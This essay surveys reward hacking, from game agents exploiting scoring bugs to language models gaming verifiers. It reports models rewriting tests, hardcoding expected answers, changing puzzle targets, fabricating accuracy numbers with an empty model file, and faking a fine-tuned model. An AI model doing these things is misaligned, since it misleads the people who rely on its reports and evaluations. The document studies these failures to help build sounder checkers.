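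People may disagree about whether the "true" reward in these results describes a better outcome than the proxy. In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the result counted as a failure because the treatment cost more. Many patients would prefer that treatment. The experiment still shows that strong optimisation can improve one measure while worsening another.

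The experiments used fairly small networks trained on single tasks. Later cases that drew on knowledge from much larger models partly support the link between capability and exploitation. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with NetHack, a dungeon game in which an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent received rewards from the game's hand-coded check for success and from a model trained on a language model's judgments of progress. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task that had often defeated earlier methods.

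Instead of looking for the Oracle, the agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the check recorded a success. The hallucination was a normal part of the game, and the flaw was that the check relied on appearances. None of the earlier algorithms tested in this environment had found the trick. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had made the search more powerful.

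In an experiment with the building game Minecraft, more specialised knowledge seems to have prevented an exploit. Researchers trained agents to imitate videos of human players, then rewarded them for obtaining useful items. If an agent clicked on an item in the recipe book and quickly closed the inventory, the item appeared without being crafted. The agent could not use the item, but the reward function counted it. An agent trained on a broad range of play learned this shortcut and did not learn to make even a simple pickaxe.

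Another agent, which had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, did not. The researchers attributed this to its already strong grasp of basic crafting. An agent that can craft real tools can use them to earn larger rewards, which phantom items don't make possible. Skill at a task may therefore protect against an exploit when playing as intended earns more reward, whereas a better search may uncover exploits that nobody knew about. Two anecdotes cannot establish either effect in general, but they suggest that some of the abilities that make an agent "more capable" can make exploitation more likely, while others can make it less likely.

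### What these exploits share with attacks on reward models

In all these cases, an optimiser tried many behaviours and kept those that scored well. The evolution strategy that exploited the scoring bug in Qbert had no information about the game's code and used only scores, like the attack that found high-scoring gibberish. Both searches found inputs that ordinary use would be unlikely to reveal. Lehman and colleagues report that even the developers of the original Qbert did not know of the bug, though they had worked on a different version of the game.

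The results also surprised the people who set up the search, much as strange high-scoring answers surprise the developers of reward models. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score meant a good race, and the StarCraft team thought rising rewards meant progress until they watched the battles. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the relationship between a learning system and its reward function as adversarial, whether or not the function is a neural network.

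These hand-coded rewards don't use a trained evaluator, which could give a wrong estimate. CoastRunners counted targets correctly and did not estimate how well the boat was racing. Its score therefore contained no error that better training examples could have corrected, unlike the score for the padded answer.

The aircraft simulator and the NetHack check resemble a fooled network more closely, because both produced false outputs. The simulator calculated the force as zero, and the check identified another monster as the Oracle. But these errors came from code that people had written, so programmers could correct them directly.

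OpenAI made a similar distinction in its account of the boat race, where a hand-coded score had sent the boat in circles. It suggested that a system might learn a common-sense reward from many similar games, and that this reward would probably favour finishing the race. It then warned that if neural networks produced the learned reward, adversarial examples could give it "unnatural" regions of high reward that matched no reasonable goal.

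## What happens when language models game tests and test harnesses?

Developers now train language models on many tasks with rewards that come from a program, like the points in CoastRunners. The model writes code or solves a problem, and a verifier marks the result right or wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that people have widely assumed such rewards are hard to game.

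Reports of models gaming their tests often group three different problems together. A wrong program can pass tests that cover too few cases. An answer can satisfy a checker that measures only a stand-in for what the designers want. A model that can edit files can also change the test harness to report success.

Incomplete tests and stand-in checks are specification gaps, because the checker works as its designers intended but the rule they wrote doesn't fully capture their goal. Changing the harness is tampering. Verifiers can also have implementation faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that accepts printed output as evidence that a program works. None of these exploits requires a trained component in the reward.

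### Wrong code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch, a set of code changes, and the harness runs tests on the patched code. Each task comes with a correct fix for comparison.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often these tests accept a wrong patch. Rajan gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and asked it to write up to three patches that would pass without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the correct fix on the same inputs and compared the results. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix.

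The first version of this audit reported a rate of 28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi's survey cites as 28.5%. That figure counted 14 tasks, but on three of them the attacker's passing patches were the correct fix.

One of the accepted wrong patches set some security variables only for the exact file names in the test. Another checked which function had called it and behaved differently if the caller was one of two test functions. One could view a test suite as a classifier that sometimes mislabels programs, but people can repair it by writing a better test instead of retraining a network.

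The success rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs. A policy in training would not see the correct fix, and when Rajan withheld it, the rate fell to 32.0%. Some of these patches may be legitimate alternatives, and counting only those that gave a different result on a case described in the bug report lowers the rate to 10.2%. The sample covers two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so these rates are rough.

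Better tests are hard to write. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repaired coding benchmark whose tests should pass every solution that satisfies the instructions and fail every other solution. The repair took engineers 404 hours. Rajan's attack still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks, including a query rewriter that was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. *Veritas* (2026) used a simpler check on a benchmark called DeepSWE, which was to delete one block of changes from the correct patch. The incomplete patch still received full marks on 36 of 106 tasks.

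Extra tests can also reject correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix too.

These attacks show what the tests permit, but models may behave differently when nobody asks them to cheat. Rajan also examined 873 solutions from the training data of an open coding model. The model's developers had kept these solutions because they passed the tests, but a review by language models judged 6.9% of them wrong. One solution checked for the random seeds that the test used and returned stored answers. A similar review of 1,344 passing patches from leading models on DeepSWE confirmed only 12 as wrong, though Rajan treats this as a lower bound.

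Training does not always make false acceptances more common. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. They call a false positive exploitable when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. In another experiment they review, accuracy fell to 0.6% with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The policy did not exploit a flaw that rewarded its trigger only half the time.

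### A checker that tests the wrong property

Most of those coding tests measured the right thing, a program's behaviour, but on too few inputs. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a checker that measured a proxy for the intended skill.

The model reads descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule that explains which ones go east. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models answered instead that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west. The instructions asked for the underlying pattern, but the checker tested only whether an answer gave each train the correct direction, so it accepted the list. Adding more trains would not solve the problem, because a model could list those too.

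Helff and colleagues renamed the trains, for example from train 0 to train A, to detect when a model had listed train names instead of giving a general rule. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not.

GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the original check but failed the renamed one on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. The full-sized GPT-5 did so on only one. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models that the researchers believed had no RLVR training never did so at any difficulty. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when allowed more reasoning, going from none at its lowest setting to 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest. Some answers made the list look like a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has this car, or this one", with each car named individually.

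Those comparisons cannot isolate the cause, since OpenAI does not publish its training details. The researchers therefore trained two copies of an open 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the checker used during training. With the original checker, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original tasks then kept rising while the score on the renamed tasks levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. The copy trained with renamed trains showed almost no gap. A better rule was enough to remove the exploit, as we would expect if the cause was a specification gap.

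### Changing the test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) let models alter the test. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, one answer is 3 × 7 + 5.

The model receives two files and can rewrite both. One contains the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and the other contains the test. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A separate score, which plays no part in training, checks the answer against the original puzzle. An attempt counts as a hack if it passes the test but fails this second check.

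Reinforcement learning alone taught two of eight models to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then trained those six to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. That model had sometimes cheated without being asked when it could not find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed its test, as is common practice, so about 1.2% of the examples were hacks.

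After imitating these examples, the six models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 80% and 90% in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers first removed the few hacks from the examples, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked and solved more puzzles.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B usually rewrote the test so that it always passed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and changed the target to a number it could reach. In the puzzle above, it could change 26 to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7.

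Rewriting the test is clearly tampering. Changing the target is closer to the case of the self-driving car with the faulty GPS, because the test still works but receives false information. Developers could prevent both by storing the test and the puzzle where the model cannot edit them.

A model that learns to exploit one kind of flaw can also exploit another. Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained models ordinary programming problems with some of the tests visible. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to overwrite tests, but here it wrote the expected answers into its programs, which exploits incomplete tests. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that another language model flagged as cheating rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards.

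*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured cheating in 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on longer tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Harder versions had the same loopholes but took more work to complete honestly, and the rates rose to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 shares its architecture and early training with R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, and it cheated in only 0.6% of runs on the standard tasks. Other differences in their later training could explain part of that gap.

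These rates cover much more than tampering. The most common exploits were faking or skipping required steps, at 31%, and using answers left in nearby files, at 24%. Restricting file access, checking each step and protecting the grading code cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before.

### A sound checker and the wrong theorem

Formal proof is the extreme case, because the checker can be right every time and still reward the wrong thing. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel verifies each proof, and if it accepts one, the formal statement is a theorem. But a person or a model first has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is right.

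*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of Lean problems and found many bad translations. One problem concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence. Its translation required that no smaller number be a period, but zero trivially counts as a period, so nothing could satisfy the condition. Because contradictory assumptions imply any conclusion, a model could prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics.

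Ammanamanchi and colleagues also cite Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system called Aristotle solved a weaker version than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, and 398 of the warnings came with a computer-checkable proof that the statement was defective. The total counts several versions of the same collections, so these figures are not error rates. Some defects also make problems harder. Two models solved none of 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. After the researchers corrected the translations, one model solved three and the other solved two.

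An incorrect translation of mathematics into formal language can look right. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a formal statement with contradictory assumptions that passed a check because its translation back into ordinary language seemed faithful. The project now replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19% of automatic translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning in some way.

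Such errors are gaps in the specification, so a more accurate proof checker would not remove them. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) recommends that people approve the formal statements before an AI system starts proving them.

A similar problem arises when a model translates a written proof into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about a polynomial, with a proof that factored the polynomial incorrectly, and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot found the right factors and returned a valid proof. Passing Lean's check established the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

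Proof checkers can also have implementation faults and be tampered with. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a kernel-verified proof. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Rajan describes a case in which an attacker got a proof accepted by turning off part of the kernel's check.

### Models that can read the checker

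Attackers usually find adversarial images by following a network's gradients or by trying many inputs. A language model that can open the test file can instead work out from the code what would pass, and succeed on its first attempt.

In an example from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission and noticed that the script checked for three numbers and a model file but never loaded the model. It then made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. In its written reasoning, the model described this as prioritising a valid submission when time was short. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification of this sort, although such text may not reveal what led to the choice.

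*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* offers evidence that models can respond to what a scoring rule means. The model could follow a hint by answering with an odd number. It followed the hint when doing so would raise a field called "reward" and, as training went on, increasingly when it would raise "score" or "grade". It did not follow the hint when doing so would raise "cost" or "loss", which are normally minimized. Adversarial changes to an image, such as tiny changes to the pixels of a panda photo, do not depend on the meaning of a word in this way.

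Exploits do not always involve this kind of reasoning. For *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, trained GPT-OSS-20b on examples of cheating and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". Early in training, 35 of 56 exploits had none of these words in the reasoning, and those exploits looked accidental. Later, only about one in six lacked them.

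A model can also reason about a learned evaluator. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions that a model could write "this response deserves a high score" in an answer that it knows another language model will grade. Exploits of either hand-coded or learned rewards can therefore involve understanding the evaluator, unlike typical adversarial images.

### Cheating without a faulty reward

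A model that understands a test may cheat on it even if it was never rewarded for cheating. The same post calls cheating on a prompted task "task gaming", whatever its cause. It distinguishes this from "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which a flawed training reward reinforces the unwanted behaviour.

In the post's example of task gaming, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy an existing model and add random noise so that the result would look fine-tuned. The post suggests that even a sound reward could encourage this, if it taught a model to persist at all costs.

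The training runs by Helff and colleagues and by Khalifa and colleagues show both phenomena, because the models cheated instead of following their instructions and earned reward for it. The rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* show only task gaming, as does o4-mini's unprompted cheating on the arithmetic puzzles. Rajan's attacker does not clearly show either, because it was instructed to write wrong patches.

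The two kinds of exploitation would be harder to separate in a model that treats high reward as its task. The forum post reported no known examples of such models. OpenAI has since reported that training checkpoints of several leading models reason, without special prompting, about what their grader will reward. It counts this as reward-seeking only if the model also acts on those beliefs.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that reinforcement learning against a flawed checker does not reliably teach models to cheat. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted flaw, and paired each flawed checker with a secure one. It added hints that made the flaws possible to discover, then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Across many variations of the training, the models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless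 the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weaker tests had missed.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. Over 20,000 attempts, a model that cheats once in 10,000 would cheat about twice, which gives training little to reinforce, while one that cheats once in 100 would cheat about 200 times. This may also help explain why a small share of cheating examples had such a large effect on some models in Countdown-Code.

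The model family seems to matter as well. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

Reinforcement learning taught cheating more readily in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding environments with exploitable rewards. Both models reliably learned to cheat and also cheated in new environments with a different structure. They were much larger than the models EleutherAI trained by reinforcement learning and came from other families, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from the environments.

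## Are simulators and test suites themselves models that can be wrong?

A critic can accept that a simulator or test harness contains no trained model and still deny that this justifies treating learned rewards separately. A physics engine is a model of physics, and a test suite is a model of what a correct program does. People wrote both, but both can be wrong. The hide-and-seek agents that rode a box over a wall relied on a push that no real body could give itself in mid-air. When a lookup table passes the tests for a query rewriter, the tests mark an incorrect program as correct. In both cases, a search found an input on which a model gives a false output. That matches the broad definition of an adversarial example except for the word "trained", and the critic sees no reason why it should matter whether a programmer or a training algorithm produced the model.

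The objection is strongest for simulators, because hand-coded and learned models can do the same job. A simulator works out what happens next, given the current situation and an action. Programmers can write rules for this, or a neural network called a world model can learn it from recordings.

### When the environment is a trained network

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a game. In the original game, based on the shooter Doom, the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. To build the copy, they recorded 10,000 games played with random moves, then trained one network to compress each frame and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die.

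In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that stopped the monsters from firing in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. This trick does not exist in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually reaches situations unlike the training data, where the world model is wrong. Their agent could also read the world model's internal state, which is like letting a player see the game engine's memory.

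A setting called temperature controls how random the predictions are. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the learned game but only 193 in the real one, fewer than the 210 that random moves achieve. At 1.15, it survived 918 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one. The low-temperature result is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks, because the predicted monsters never fired at 0.1, whatever the agent did. The extinguished fireballs are better evidence, because whether they went out depended on how the agent moved.

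The reward rule was an exact count of steps, and the error was in the network that determined what happened and when the count stopped. The exploit came from a fitting error, because it would have disappeared if that network had matched the real game on all inputs. Reward hacking can therefore amount to finding an adversarial example when the trained model is part of the environment, so the original conclusion, which limited this to learned models that supply the reward, is too narrow.

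Robotics researchers now train policies in world models that generate video, often with a learned reward as well. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the world model showed a robot grasping an object, but the same actions failed on the real robot. Small errors grow because the model predicts each stretch of video from frames it has already generated. A second network classifies those frames as success or failure, so even a correct classification can reward a grasp that would fail on the real robot.

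Their remedy resembles collecting fresh feedback for a reward model. They trained the world model on 1,500 recordings of the original policy, improved the policy inside it, then added 1,000 recordings of the improved policy. They also started some imagined attempts close to the difficult moments of a task, which left less time for errors to build up. For policies initially trained on very few demonstrations, average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that kept its world model fixed reached 50.9% and gained nothing on the longest tasks. The two methods used different video models, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the new recordings.

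The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that such updates are needed because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that the policy reaches only after it has changed. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a third network, which estimates how unreliable each imagined stretch of video is and softens the reward accordingly.

The table sorts exploits by whether people wrote the reward and the environment or trained them.

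| | Hand-coded environment | Learned environment |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded reward | Seekers in hide-and-seek ride boxes over walls, using a flaw in the physics engine | An agent puts out fireballs in the predicted Doom game of Ha and Schmidhuber |
| Learned reward | A simulated claw blocks the camera and only appears to hold an object | A robot earns reward for an imagined grasp that fails in reality, in the work of Jiang and colleagues |

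A case's position in the table does not show what went wrong. The claw exploited a learned reward, but the error was in the raters' judgments. The boat circling in CoastRunners would share a cell with the hide-and-seek agents, even though the boat's environment worked as designed.

### One definition for wrong rewards and wrong simulators

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) provides formal support for the objection. A transition model T gives the probability of each possible next situation after each action. Keep the reward rule fixed, and let J_T(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect if the world behaves as T describes. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

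J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In words, π is better than π′ under T but worse under T′. Skalse and colleagues defined hackable rewards in the same way, with two reward functions in place of two transition models. If T is the real world and T′ is a simulator, a developer who relies on the simulator to compare these policies will pick π′, which is worse in the real world.

A two-state example from one of the paper's proofs can be turned into a story about a robot. The robot stands on a platform and earns 1 point for every step it stays there. At each step it holds either the left rail or the right rail. The left rail is sound. The right rail gives way 10% of the time, and a robot that falls earns nothing more. The simulator has the two rails the wrong way round. If each point counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, always holding a sound rail is worth

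1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,

while always holding a faulty rail is worth

1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 5.26.

Holding the left rail is therefore worth 10 in reality and 5.26 in the simulator, and the values are reversed for the right rail. A policy trained in the simulator learns to hold the faulty rail. The calculation is the same whether a programmer mixed up the rails or a network learned the mistake from poor recordings.

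The main theorem shows that such reversals are nearly unavoidable. Two transition models are exploitable if they rank the policies differently, neither makes all policies equally good, and the set of policies under comparison includes at least one policy together with all its close neighbours. The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its value in each model. If some change raises one value and lowers the other, a small step in each direction gives a pair of policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists, the models must rank every policy the same way. The result still holds when the comparison includes only nearly optimal policies, so developers cannot avoid the problem by ignoring bad ones. The theorem also covers reward functions and includes the earlier result of Skalse and colleagues as a special case.

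Like that earlier result, the theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, not that training will find it or that the reversal is large. A second theorem limits the size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let γ be the discount (0.9 in the example), and let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest total reward possible. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of possible outcomes of a single action. The models cannot both prefer opposite policies by more than

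h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For the rails, h is 10 and δ is 0.1, so the limit is about 4.74, which equals the difference between 10 and 5.26. If δ were 0.01, the limit would be only 0.83 out of 10. But with a discount of 0.99, h is 100, and the limit for that same simulator rises to about 50 out of 100. A simulator that is accurate enough for short tasks can therefore be badly misleading on long ones.

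The paper proves that any exploitable pair of transition models can be restated as a hackable reward, by keeping the real world's transitions and constructing a proxy reward that favors the same wrong policy as the simulator. However, some reward errors cannot be restated as simulator errors. Suppose the designers want a machine to press a red button, but its reward function rewards pressing a blue one. No mistake about what happens after a press could have the same effect, because the reward depends only on which button the machine presses.

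### Simulator exploitation as reward hacking

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the connection from the side of training. Developers usually train a world model to make its average prediction error small. A policy does not visit average situations, though, and a model that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about one crucial step that the policy learns to repeat. Dann and his co-authors would instead choose the simulator that minimises

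the maximum, over all policies, of | value in the real world − value in the simulator |.

They then map the problem onto human feedback. The real world corresponds to what people want, the simulator to the reward model, and the "reality gap" between simulated and real performance to reward hacking. They call the two problems "formally isomorphic", meaning that both have the same mathematical structure.

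This leads to a method similar to the adversarial training of reward models. Under certain smoothness conditions, the largest gap in value is at most a constant times the largest total prediction error that any policy can accumulate in the real world. Developers can therefore reward a separate policy for finding situations where the simulator predicts badly, then retrain the simulator on what actually happens in them. On five simulated control tasks, this reduced error in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, although average error rose on one task. In a further test on four tasks, policies trained only in the improved simulators came close to the best possible real performance, while policies trained in simulators built the usual way failed on three of the four.

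This is good evidence that learned simulators and learned rewards share a problem. It is weaker evidence for the critic's wider claim, because Dann and colleagues say their framework applies to agents that optimise an imperfect *learned* model. Their remedy is to collect examples and refit the model, but a hand-written physics engine has no fitting step to repeat.

The translation also leaves out a difference between simulators and reward models. Recordings of the real world show what happened, so a simulator that matched them everywhere would be right. But raters can be mistaken, as they were about the robot's claw, so a reward model could agree with them everywhere and still reward the wrong thing.

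### Two ways to beat a Go program

Attacks on the Go program KataGo show how hard it can be to tell a flaw in the rules from a flaw in a network. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a policy to play against a fixed copy of KataGo, which was part of the policy's environment. The policy's reward was the result of the game, and it could run KataGo's network on positions but could not see the network's weights.

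One attack on KataGo seems to exploit the scoring rules. The attacker secures a corner of the board and leaves a few stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo appears to have won and passes, then the attacker passes too, which ends the game. Human players would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them before counting. The rules used for computer Go remove stones only in certain clear-cut cases, so these stones stay on the board and KataGo gets no points for the territory around them. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

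Wang, Gleave and their co-authors reject the explanation that the exploit came from a mismatch between human and computer rules. KataGo had trained on variants of these computer rules more often than on any other set, it received the rules as an input, and the researchers had switched off its options for more human-like play. A network that correctly predicted the result under those rules would not have passed. The exploit therefore came from a fitting error. If the developers had trained KataGo only on human rules and then scored it by computer rules, the same games would have shown a specification gap.

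The other attack, called cyclic, clearly exploits a flaw in the network. The attacker, which loses to human amateurs, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win, and this prediction often changes only one move before the capture. The attack won 72% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, far more than it needs to beat any human.

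These games are not reward hacking if the aim was to beat KataGo, but a developer who wanted a strong Go player and used KataGo as a sparring partner would consider them reward hacking. The reward was exact, but KataGo, a trained network in the environment, had a weakness, so training produced a player that amateurs can beat.

The two attacks needed different repairs. The researchers stopped the passing attack with a hand-written rule that barred KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games against versions of KataGo that did little search, but with more training, it won 47% of games against a much stronger configuration. *Can Go AIs be adversarially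 robust?* (2024) describes a new cyclic attack that won 65% of games against a later network. The developers added positions from that attack to the training data, but another version of the attack won 56% of games against the next network.

### What the word "trained" adds

The critic is right that in all these cases one thing represents another inaccurately. If "model error" means only that, the term covers learned rewards, physics engines and test suites. But this broader meaning leaves out several facts that hold only for functions fitted to data.

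The errors of a fitted function depend on its training data. The Doom model was trained only on recordings of random play, so a skilled policy soon reached situations that the recordings didn't cover. Different recordings would have led to errors in different situations. The flaw that let agents ride boxes came from a coded rule about when they could push themselves, and programmers can create or remove such a flaw only by editing the code.

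Corrections to a learned model also spread further than corrections to a test suite. In the earlier example of the padded answer, one new training example changed the weight on length, which changed the score of every answer whose length differed from its quality. A new test for a query rewriter rejects only the programs that fail that test. Training examples are therefore more powerful than tests but harder to control, as KataGo's developers found when the cyclic attack returned in new forms.

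Separately trained networks can share a weakness that nobody put there. Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs that are stronger than humans. These rates are low, but high for a player that loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero with it, and others have since used it against several more programs. Separate programmers can also make the same mistake, but anyone can read their code and see the assumption they shared. Nobody can yet read a network's weights that way, so researchers have to test whether a weakness transfers. Some don't transfer well, such as those exploited by Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on reward models.

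A fitted function also has a definite target, whereas a hand-written program is wrong only relative to what someone wanted it to represent. The hide-and-seek environment used the MuJoCo physics engine, and flaws in the simulated physics counted as errors because the designers expected realistic movement. Dann and colleagues instead used MuJoCo tasks as the "real environment" against which they judged their learned simulators, so a network that failed to reproduce a MuJoCo quirk would have been wrong.

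A simulator can combine both kinds of model. Engineers often adjust the constants in a hand-written simulator, such as friction coefficients, until it matches measurements of a real machine. The equations are still hand-written, but the constants are fitted to data and can be wrong outside the measured conditions. The sorting test still works if it is applied to each part separately.

Some exploits do not involve a wrong simulator. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary search to configure a real electronic circuit, so there was no simulated physics to get wrong. They wanted the circuit to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second, and they removed the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. The search found a design that scored nearly perfectly but generated no steady signal of its own. It had become a radio receiver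 that amplified signals from nearby computers. The scoring rule used only two thousandths of a second of output at a time, and over that period the signals looked stable enough.

CoastRunners avoids the objection for a different reason. Its lagoon and reappearing targets do not represent anything outside the game, so they cannot be inaccurate. In the terms of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the transition models T and T′ are identical, so they can never rank two policies in opposite orders. A critic could still call the score a model of good racing, but "model" would then mean any measure that someone uses in place of what they want, and the score's error would still be a specification gap.

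## What do comparisons of learned and hand-coded checkers show?

If learned rewards are a special case, replacing a hand-coded rule with a network should change what a policy learns even when the task stays the same. The boat race, the robot's claw and the altered arithmetic tests differ in many ways besides the source of the reward, so comparing them can't settle this. A few experiments come closer because they train the same policy on the same problems with different checkers.

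### Checking answers in mathematics

Mathematics problems with short answers suit this comparison because the checker only has to decide whether a final answer matches a known one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 answers from language models and had GPT-4o judge whether each one matched the reference answer. They tested three widely used rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong model.

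Around 99% or more of the answers the rules accepted were right (their precision), but on average they accepted only about 86% of the right answers (their recall). For example, they rejected an angle given as 45° when the reference answer was π/4.

A language model can recognise that these two angles are equal, so Huang and colleagues added one as a second stage to reconsider answers that the rule had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with several versions of this two-stage checker and with the rule alone. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o marked the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions to estimate the true reward.

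| Second stage after the rule | Parameters | Fake answers accepted in a separate test | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks |
| General language model | 1.5 billion | 12.3% | Reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks |
| The same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 1.5 billion | 18.8% | Policy exploited it from about step 450 |
| xVerify, a specialised checker | 3 billion | 0.4% | Reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks |

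Fine-tuning made the second checker more accurate on ordinary answers. On those the rule had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 training steps, the policy's reward surged while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. In one case the right answer was 0.3, and the checker output reasoning that treated the brace as a set containing 0.3 and concluded that the two were equal.

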